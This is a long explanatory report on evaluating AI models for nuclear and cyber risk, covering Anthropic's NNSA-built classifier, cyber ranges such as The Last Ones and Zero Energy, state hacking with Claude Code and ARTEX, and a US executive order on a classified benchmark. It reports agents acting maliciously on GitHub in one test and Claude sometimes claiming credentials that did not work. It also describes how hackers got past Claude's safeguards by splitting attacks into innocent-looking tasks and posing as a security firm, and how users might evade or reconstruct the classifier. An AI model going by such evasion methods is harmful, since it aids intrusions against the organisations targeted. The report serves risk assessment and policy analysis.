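After about a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company's team. The company doesn't name the level, but the list was presumably unclassified, since staff could build it into a commercial product.

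The list lets a company use classified knowledge without learning it. An NNSA specialist may know that a certain question is worrying because it touches on a classified design problem, but the company needs to know only that it is worrying. Indicators vague enough to share leave out some information, so they will also fit some innocent conversations.

Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that can label conversations as they happen. The NNSA could not share classified examples and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic data. The NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate a larger set, some harmful and some benign. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

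By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on a limited amount of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic called this an experimental addition to its safeguards and did not say what share of conversations it covered. The share matters because a classifier that sees a tenth of all traffic can catch at most about a tenth of the dangerous conversations, however accurate it is.

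### What the accuracy figures rest on

In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The test set contained more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

These figures also give a rough idea of how many of the prompts were benign. If h is the harmful share of the test set, then

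0.948h + (1 − h) = 0.962,

which makes h about 0.73. With 300 prompts, that would be about 219 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed 11 or so, and about 81 benign ones.

Zero false alarms on 81 benign prompts is weak evidence that a classifier's false-alarm rate is very low. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of such prompts would have about a 44% chance of flagging none of the 81. At the 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with a true rate as high as 3.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm.

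The detection rate also has a weakness, because the harmful test prompts and the classifier were both based on NNSA examples. A real proliferator might phrase questions differently, or avoid mentioning weapons and ask about a metal, a machine tool and a detonator in separate conversations.

Real traffic was harder to classify. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second stage, hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together for more context. The company also reports that the classifier caught harmful content in use, but its only example is of its own red-teamers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know the classifier was running. This is a useful blind check, though Anthropic doesn't say how many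 prompts they sent or how many the classifier missed.

### Ten dangerous chats in ten million

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare enough. In a hypothetical example, a company runs a classifier on 10 million chats, of which 10 are dangerous. The classifier catches 95% of dangerous chats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Dangerous chats | Harmless chats |
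|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| Flagged | 9 or 10 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 0 or 1 | about 9,990,000 |

The chance that a flagged chat is really dangerous is

P(dangerous | flagged) = db / (db + f(1 − b)),

where d is the detection rate (0.95), f is the false-alarm rate (0.001) and b is the base rate, the share of all chats that are dangerous (0.000001). The answer is about 0.00095, or one flagged chat in roughly 1,050.

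Improving the detection rate hardly changes this, because even a perfect rate would catch, on average, only half a dangerous chat more. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 9,000 of the 10,000 false alarms. Anthropic's 94.8% detection rate therefore matters less than its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, which it hasn't published. That rate may well be lower than the rate on nuclear prompts, because most people ask Claude about unrelated things. It can also jump in a week when a war leads many people to ask about uranium.

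Reviewers then have to find the nine or ten real cases among 10,000 chats. At five minutes per chat, this takes 833 hours, or about 21 weeks for one full-time reviewer. Reviewers who see a thousand harmless chats for every dangerous one will also tend to dismiss chats too quickly. A second automated stage can make the job manageable. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real cases, reviewers would have about 109 chats to read, nine of them dangerous.

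Reviewers have to judge what the user is trying to do. A detailed question about implosion might come from a physics student, a novelist, an arms-control analyst or a weapons programme, and a single chat often doesn't show which. Reviewers need to look at the account's other conversations, while reading as little as possible of an innocent person's chats. They also need a rule for what to do next, such as asking the user to explain, closing the account or telling the authorities.

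Company staff without clearances can't tell whether the model's answer was correct. The company needs a way to pass the most serious cases to cleared staff at the NNSA, who may be unable to share their conclusions. Anthropic's second stage also reviews only conversations that the classifier has already flagged, and a user who splits a project into innocent-looking pieces might never be flagged.

### Whether knowledge is the obstacle

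Some critics doubt that any of this addresses the main difficulty of building a bomb. A post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2025) points out that a bomb also needs fissile material, which is "difficult to impossible to get", and concludes that weapons designed by chatbots won't be a problem soon, if ever. The post includes comments on chatbots' bomb designs by Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, who gave one chatbot an F for its version of Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb. Bad diagrams from 2025 are poor evidence about the models of late 2026. The argument about fissile material is stronger because it would hold even if a model drew the design perfectly. The post nevertheless describes the NNSA's interest in the matter as understandable.

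In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, held a series of workshops with a disarmament centre in Vienna. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* reports that the specialists who took part also considered nuclear material the main bottleneck, and worried most about its theft and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. International rules require the strictest category of protection for as little as 2 kilograms of plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more.

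On this view, testers should focus less on bomb physics and more on whether a model helps someone get past a nuclear facility's security. A model might piece together the facility's layout from scattered public documents, plan a way through its layers of security, or write convincing messages to deceive its staff. The Forum suggests that testing and strengthening the facilities may be better than concentrating on the models. Companies would not need weapons secrets for such work, but they would still lack realistic information about plant security, much of which is also sensitive or classified.

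The argument that nuclear material is the bottleneck is convincing for a terrorist group, which can't make plutonium and would have to steal it, but much less so for a state. A government with reactors or centrifuges can produce its own material, and the details of how to do so are Restricted Data. A model that explained a critical step in enrichment would directly help a state produce that material.

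The argument also doesn't cover radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and don't need plutonium or enriched uranium. Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only in the radiological domain.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and makes a different objection. In Gault's *Anthropic Has a Plan* (2025), she called Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

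The Morland case suggests that Khlaaf underestimates what people can learn from public sources, as does the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic weapon on paper from public information in 1976. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work. A classifier may also be useful even if the model contains no secret information, because it can reveal that somebody is trying to build a weapon. Still, the NNSA's results could help settle her doubt about Claude itself, but they are secret.

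The indicators could also give secrets away. A list of the questions that alarm weapons specialists reveals what they think is important, and under the rule on combinations, a list can be classified even if each item on it is harmless. If the classifier blocked answers, a patient user could vary a question slightly, note which versions got through and reconstruct part of the list.

The NNSA limited the list to information it had already decided it could share, so someone who reconstructed all of it would learn nothing more. A company can also make the list harder to reconstruct by silently flagging conversations for review instead of blocking them. Broader indicators reveal less but also flag more innocent people. The NNSA has to accept some false alarms to protect its secrets, and the company's reviewers have to deal with them.

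### Whether other developers have followed

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that any developer could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

It is unclear whether any developer has adopted the method. The Frontier Model Forum's account of its 2025 workshops names none that has, and mentions classifiers only as one possible safeguard, alongside removing certain information from models. Its aims for future work include tests that need no classified information, which would avoid the dependence on the NNSA.

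The software is probably the easier part to copy. To repeat the whole process, a developer would need a model in a secure facility, a year of attention from NNSA specialists and a list of indicators based on what they found. Large companies can arrange this through private contacts with the government, but Zhang and Henderson warn that smaller ones will need a clear procedure as their models improve. They want the government to say at what point a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy and how developers should test for it.

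The classifier also offers little protection when a developer publishes a model's weights, since downloaded copies run without it. Zhang and Henderson argue that the weights might count as Restricted Data if people can extract nuclear secrets from them. The NNSA would have to test an open-weight model before its release.

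## Tests for cyberattack capability

Cyber tests come closer to the real act than tests for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons do, because testers can build a computer network and let a model attack it, but can't let a model help someone release a biological virus. Software can also grade most of the results. The main weakness of these tests is that most of the networks have had nobody defending them.

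### What a state operation requires

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group based in China. In December 2024, the White House confirmed that the group had broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies. The hackers stole call records, intercepted the calls and texts of selected people in government and politics, and entered the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

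To carry out an operation like this, hackers first have to get in, often through a software flaw. A "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, is especially valuable because no fix exists. The hackers then have to move from machine to machine, collecting passwords and privileges on the way to the data they want. They must also stay hidden, because defenders who notice them can shut them out. In July 2025, hackers linked to Salt Typhoon entered a European telecommunications company through a flaw in a Citrix device, but defenders spotted them before they got deeper into the network. A state that wants to cut off power or water also has to get from office computers to the industrial control systems that run the machinery.

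Public tests cover these abilities unevenly.

| Ability | Public tests | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws | Tests on real software | Some tests give the model the flaw |
| Moving through a network | Simulated networks | Small networks without real users |
| Staying hidden | A few puzzles about evasion | Almost no tests against active defenders |
| Reaching industrial systems | One British simulation | Few results |

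### Single-skill puzzles

The simplest cyber test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The score is the share of attempts that succeed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes UK AISI's suite of 96 narrow tasks at four levels, from problems for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge to problems for experts with at least ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

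Human hackers compete on similar puzzles, which allows a rough comparison. At a November 2025 contest run by the company Hack The Box, teams using AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was only 1.69. The best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster, but they solved at most 32 of the 36 challenges, while one human team solved them all. These figures come from Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026), which relies on the organiser's data.

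The contest suggests that AI helps weaker teams proportionally more. But at a larger Hack The Box event in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams brought AI agents, while most of the weaker teams did not. If attackers behave similarly, already skilled groups may gain the most in practice.

Puzzles can also test evasion, the ability to stay hidden, separately from other skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber capabilities, compares the model with an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 100% on network attacks, up from 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evasion it was 52%, up from 51%. A model's overall cyber score can therefore rise even when the model barely improves at evasion, which long espionage campaigns depend on.

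### Flaws in real software

Tests on real software are less artificial than puzzles, in which the designer plants the weakness and knows that a solution exists. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. In a joint assessment with UK AISI, CAISI (2026) reported that the most capable models reached the last stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

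The testers supply the flaw, so this score doesn't measure how well a model finds new ones. OpenAI has given some evidence on discovery. It said that GPT-6 Astra found and used two zero-days during a test, and that the company was reporting them to the software's maintainers. Fortune (2026) also calls that test ExploitBench, but describes it as an OpenAI-built benchmark of 20 serious flaws. OpenAI may have used a separate version, so its results can't safely be compared with CAISI's.

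Defenders' use of models gives another indication of attack capability. From April 2026, Anthropic let 13 large American companies use Mythos Preview to look for flaws. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a summary of a study that puts the increase in disclosed flaws at about 120% relative to 267 Chinese technology companies, and about 40% relative to 26 large companies from elsewhere. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, and they may have had other reasons to find more flaws. Even a 40% increase would matter to an intelligence agency if the model helped its hackers as much as it helped those companies' engineers.

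### How long a task a model can finish

To turn its puzzle results into a trend, UK AISI measures each task by how long it takes a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Models tend to succeed less often on longer tasks, so testers can estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, this length was 16 minutes, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. This figure is for a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words that the model processes) per task.

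If the length doubles every d months, then after t months it is

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/d),

where L₀ is the length at the start. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated d at 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The change is larger than it may sound. Over a year, a doubling time of 8 months multiplies the length by 2.8, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. Starting from 16 minutes, that is the difference between tasks of about 45 minutes and tasks of about an hour and a half.

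Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. UK AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks were too short. The longest takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Testers cannot find the task length at which a model starts to fail if it never fails. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that UK AISI could not calculate a task length at all.

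The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly robust by comparison. Leaving out any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. UK AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's data on general software tasks. Lyptus Research, which tested cyber skills with ten security professionals, found 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used a 50% success rate and different tasks, so exact agreement was unlikely.

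However, these studies all use much the same method and share its limits. UK AISI's tasks are self-contained, and even a task that takes an expert 12 hours is far shorter than an operation that takes a team months. UK AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction.

### The Last Ones

Testers use a cyber range to see whether a model can combine many skills in one attack. The range is a simulated network of computers and services with security weaknesses, and the model has to get from initial access to a final objective. Testers score how far the model gets and how often it finishes.

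UK AISI has published results on three cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network, "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on industrial controls, and "Zero Energy" imitates a company that does sensitive research and has stronger security.

| Range | Model | Published in 2026 | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Later version of Mythos Preview | May | 6 of 10 |
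| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Later version of Mythos Preview | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The model has to explore the network, steal credentials, move between machines and take data from a protected database. The steps fall into nine milestones, and each run can use up to 100 million tokens, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

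Small failure rates compound over a long chain of steps. If every step were equally hard and the model had one chance at each, a model that succeeded 90% of the time on each step would finish all 32 in only 3% of runs. Finishing in 30% of runs would take about 96% reliability per step, and finishing in 60% would take about 98%. Real runs are less regular, because models can retry and tend to get stuck at particular points. No model had finished before Mythos Preview, which completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

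The improvement from three solved runs to six could be due to chance. If two equally capable models each had a 45% chance of solving a run, their totals over ten runs would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Stronger evidence of improvement is that the later version also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. That version was a newer checkpoint, a copy saved later in the model's development, so testing an early copy can understate the capability of the model a company eventually releases.

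The Last Ones also offers an independent check on claims that Anthropic exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 also equalled the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. That result undermines any claim that Anthropic's model was unique, but it also means that the danger extends to more than one model.

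By July, CAISI and UK AISI had seen one model solve the range in six of ten runs and another in seven. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to publish its weights, solved it once. As UK AISI had expected in April, the range no longer separated the strongest models from the rest.

### Harder ranges

The main public evidence on industrial systems comes from Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed after getting stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. The three later successes are more informative, but they come from one simulated site, and a real plant may have unusual equipment, safety systems and operators who can intervene.

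The evaluation company Vals built a cyber range in which a model has to break into one company's network to reach another organisation's systems. According to Mediafax, an OpenAI model available only to approved users met 27 of the 31 objectives, and a downloadable DeepSeek model met 21. Counting objectives gives credit for partial progress, but a spy who never reaches the second organisation has failed, even after meeting most of the objectives.

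Zero Energy is the hardest range that UK AISI has reported on. It took five months to build, with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The network has separate Windows systems for corporate work, management and research. Its traffic is encrypted or signed, and its machines have automated protection. The model's only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems. Unlike The Last Ones, the range has no planted route to the goal.

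UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra did so the first time the institute used it. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had placed at its Critical cyber level, took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

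The result has several qualifications. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had no human or AI security team, and one Windows security feature that protects stored credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute's description of this as "assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker is already partly inside. UK AISI did all the runs without internet access, a sensible precaution because agents in one of its earlier tests had acted maliciously on GitHub, a code-sharing platform.

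Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict the British result, but the two testers used different systems, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. A network with good passwords and encrypted traffic can count as hardened and still be easier to attack than one with current updates and all its protections switched on.

Hardly any public test includes a defender who responds to the attack. The Spanish company Alias Robotics reported in *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026) that attackers' success fell from 100% to 0% once defensive AI was active. The company sells such defences, and its press release claims full prevention only in "multiple configurations". The result makes it plausible that active defence matters a great deal, but not that it reliably stops the best models. The NSA's classified tests may include active defenders.

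### What states have done with models

In November 2025, Anthropic published a report on an espionage campaign that it called GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, a programming tool, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to HSToday's *Chinese State Hackers Weaponized AI to Launch Dozens of Autonomous Cyberattacks*, Anthropic said Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Claude scouted networks, wrote attack code, collected credentials, moved between machines and extracted data, while humans stepped in at four to six decision points per target.

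The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and telling the model that it worked for a legitimate security company. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and disrupted it, but the safeguards on the public product had not stopped the group from starting. This is relevant to range tests because they use models with their safeguards off, which is usually cited as reassurance that the public product is less dangerous than the tested model.

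Security researchers outside Anthropic doubted parts of the account. Some complained that the company published no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses or file signatures, that other defenders could check. Others doubted that the hackers had got such reliable results from a model that often failed for ordinary users. Anthropic acknowledged that only a small number of the intrusions succeeded and that Claude sometimes reported having credentials that did not work.

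The figure of 80 to 90% is also hard to interpret. A model that sends thousands of requests will perform most of the actions in a campaign, even if humans choose the targets, reject its false claims and decide what to steal. If the campaign would have failed without those few human decisions, the model was a fast assistant rather than an independent attacker. It isn't clear from the public account which description is closer, but either would be useful to an intelligence agency.

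Better-documented cases followed in autumn 2026. ARTEX, a free program released that July for testing network security, connects a language model to hacking tools and divides an attack among several AI agents. By November, Microsoft had seen Chinese and North Korean state groups, including Salt Typhoon, using it. They automated network reconnaissance, password attacks and the exploitation of web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX itself.

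The security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked group it calls VAPOR PANDA used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in under a fortnight. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of them, so the known success rate was below 5%. The group mainly used a DeepSeek model, and a human operator gave instructions in Mandarin. One intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens, 14 times the limit for a run on The Last Ones, though the two counts may not be strictly comparable. In iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking.

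Some models can complete a range alone, but state hackers still direct theirs. They may be using weaker models than the ones UK AISI tests, or they may want a human to decide which networks are worth the risk. ARTEX's results show that states can gain speed and scale well before they trust a model to work alone.

### From a range to a defended network

UK AISI's result covers what a model does once it has a foothold and nobody is trying to stop it. A real attacker also has to gain that foothold, and then either avoid the defenders or finish before they respond, so a model that solves Zero Energy every time would not succeed every time against a government department.

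An invented detection rate shows how much the last condition could matter. Suppose that during each hour of an attack, the defenders have a 10% chance of noticing the attacker and shutting them out. The chance of completing an attack that takes T hours is then

P = 0.9^T.

An attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median time, would have about a 1% chance of success. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, the chance would be about 20%, and at its fastest time it would be about 57%. The faster model could therefore be far more dangerous against a security team, but the range's main score does not show this difference because both models solved every run they completed. The calculation assumes that both models are equally noisy, which UK AISI did not test on its range.

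Current attack tools are easy to notice. In one campaign against Microsoft accounts, the Chinese-aligned group Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 failed sign-in attempts, at up to 2,900 a minute. Help Net Security quotes the NCSC's view that attack programs of this type "trade stealth for speed", although future ones may not. Irregular's flat evasion scores also suggest that current tools are poor at avoiding detection. Yet Storm-0940 gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, so a security team that read its alerts the next morning would have been too late to prevent it.

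Real networks can also be easier to attack than a range. They contain forgotten machines, old software and employees an attacker can deceive, none of which Zero Energy has. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Haigh warned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and that it gave no evidence about whether AI can evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

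Both of Haigh's judgements can be true because a country's networks are spread across thousands of ministries, hospitals, utilities and suppliers, and an attacker who wants any way in can try the weakest. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that by December 2026, separate AI-assisted attacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These cases confirm that government networks are vulnerable, but they don't establish how much the AI contributed or whether a human team would have failed without it.

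The range results have the same gap, because UK AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. That uplift is what matters for a state that already has skilled hackers. Salt Typhoon, for example, broke into eight telecommunications companies well before ARTEX existed. To estimate how much a model would help such a group, testers would have to compare professional teams with and without the model on the same defended range.

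## The classified US benchmark for cyber capability

Britain's public results show which models solved which cyber ranges. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which orders a classified benchmark with a similar purpose. Critics mostly accept that the test questions should be secret. They object more to the secrecy around who decides, by what rules and with what consequences.

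### What Section 3 provides

Section 3(a) gave three departments 60 days to develop the benchmark: the Treasury, the Defense Department through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through the director of its cyber-defence agency, CISA. They had to consult several others, including the national cyber director, who coordinates cyber policy in the White House, and the director of NIST. The text doesn't mention CAISI, which by then had been testing models for nearly two years.

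A model that reaches the benchmark's threshold is a "covered frontier model". The order does not publicly define the term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, after consultation with other officials. Read strictly, the phrase could refer only to choosing the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* interprets it as also covering the decision on whether each model is covered. That is the likelier meaning, because the order assigns that decision to nobody else.

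The benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework with three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
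3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, although some news reports described it as a period before public release. The order doesn't set a length for the partners' own access, so the public might wait much longer than 30 days. The government might also get much less than 30 days, because the order sets a maximum but no minimum.

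An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony in May, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying releases. The shorter period makes thorough testing harder, though. The 52-day test described earlier would have fitted into 90 days but not 30.

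The order also leaves a practical gap, because somebody has to test a model, or at least study the developer's own results, to determine whether it is covered. A developer that asks for a decision must presumably give the NSA some access or information before the 30 days begin.

Developers who take part give an intelligence agency access to an unreleased product. In return, the order provides for "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. But under Section 5(c) the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or another law. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine the terms carefully before joining. The Congressional Research Service says participants may face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-team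 results, and that federal systems holding such details could attract attackers.

Section 3(c) rules out reading "this section" as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. But the clause applies only to that section, and Section 5(a) preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws.

The designation also has a defensive purpose. Section 2 tells CISA to help government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get covered models for defence where appropriate. It also calls for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, which the White House launched in July as GOLD EAGLE.

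### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the voluntary framework had been finished by the deadline but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official conceded that the framework was unclassified but saw no need to "broadcast" it. The official did not say whether the classified benchmark was also finished.

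Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already seen a draft and submitted edits in late July, according to Politico reporting cited by Fortune (2026). Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, which also draws on Politico, reports that the companies asked, among other things, to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. A developer could hardly run such tests if every version needed its own review, but a broad exemption could let users reach a more capable version before the NSA had seen it. Whether the framework prevents that depends on how it defines a test, and the definition is not public.

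On 4 August, officials met representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The officials said the framework would stay private, although they also planned a public event to promote it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that firms outside the meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

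Defense One reports that the White House also told major developers the programme would exclude open-weight models. The exclusion makes practical sense because a limited release to trusted partners has little point if anyone can download the model a month later. The NSA can also test an open-weight model without asking once it is released. But nobody can recall the model by then, so a review before release would arguably be more useful for open models than for closed ones.

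### What the NSA has done since

On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He said many conversations with frontier developers were under way, but didn't name the companies or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running it inside a government facility or receiving it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba's remarks therefore don't show that the pre-release programme was working.

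No designation of a covered frontier model had become public by early December 2026. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level under its own policy, but that doesn't show what the NSA director decided. The order doesn't require anyone to announce a designation or report it to Congress, so there may have been none or several.

The best public sign of joint technical work concerns cryptography. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies assessed the situation with the companies but didn't name the affected systems. They concluded that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA advised operators of national-security systems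 to upgrade, and to isolate and monitor any system they couldn't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. None of this was a designation under the order, but it shows that the agencies can publish a conclusion about what frontier models have found while withholding the dangerous details.

The NSA also uses the models itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the agency was testing whether Anthropic's Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reports that the countries were China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and that the NSA was also testing the defences of American military networks. These tests come closer to a real state operation than any public cyber range. The NSA employs professional hackers, so it could also measure how much the models help state-level hackers,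 which public tests leave out, but it has not said whether it does.

#### How much it spends

The NSA's budget is classified, so outsiders can't tell how much it spends on testing models. The large sums reported by journalists cover much more than testing. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA had together spent billions on AI, including weapons that need less human control and tests of whether hostile AI could penetrate military networks or crack nuclear codes. The Next Web reported in May that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion emergency request for chips to run AI models on top-secret systems, because a shortage had left spy agencies unable to fully install or test the latest models. The agencies would presumably use those chips for intelligence analysis and hacking as well as testing.

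The order provides no new money. CISA, which helps build the benchmark, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. If the NSA has the money and CISA is short of staff, the NSA will in practice do most of the work on the benchmark.

### How a voluntary scheme can bind

A developer can refuse to take part, but it may not be able to stop the NSA from assessing its model. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." That is true of a model already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer, although a test through an ordinary account would measure the model with its safeguards on. To assess an unreleased model, the agency would need the developer's help or some other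 source of information.

The government has several ways to pressure companies to take part in the review. Campus Technology lists procurement, research funding, classified deployments, export controls and access to critical infrastructure programmes. For example, an agency could buy only models that have been through the review, so a company that wanted the contract would have to take part. The administration has not publicly confirmed any such condition. Even so, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes companies pitching ideas to keep government contracts flowing.

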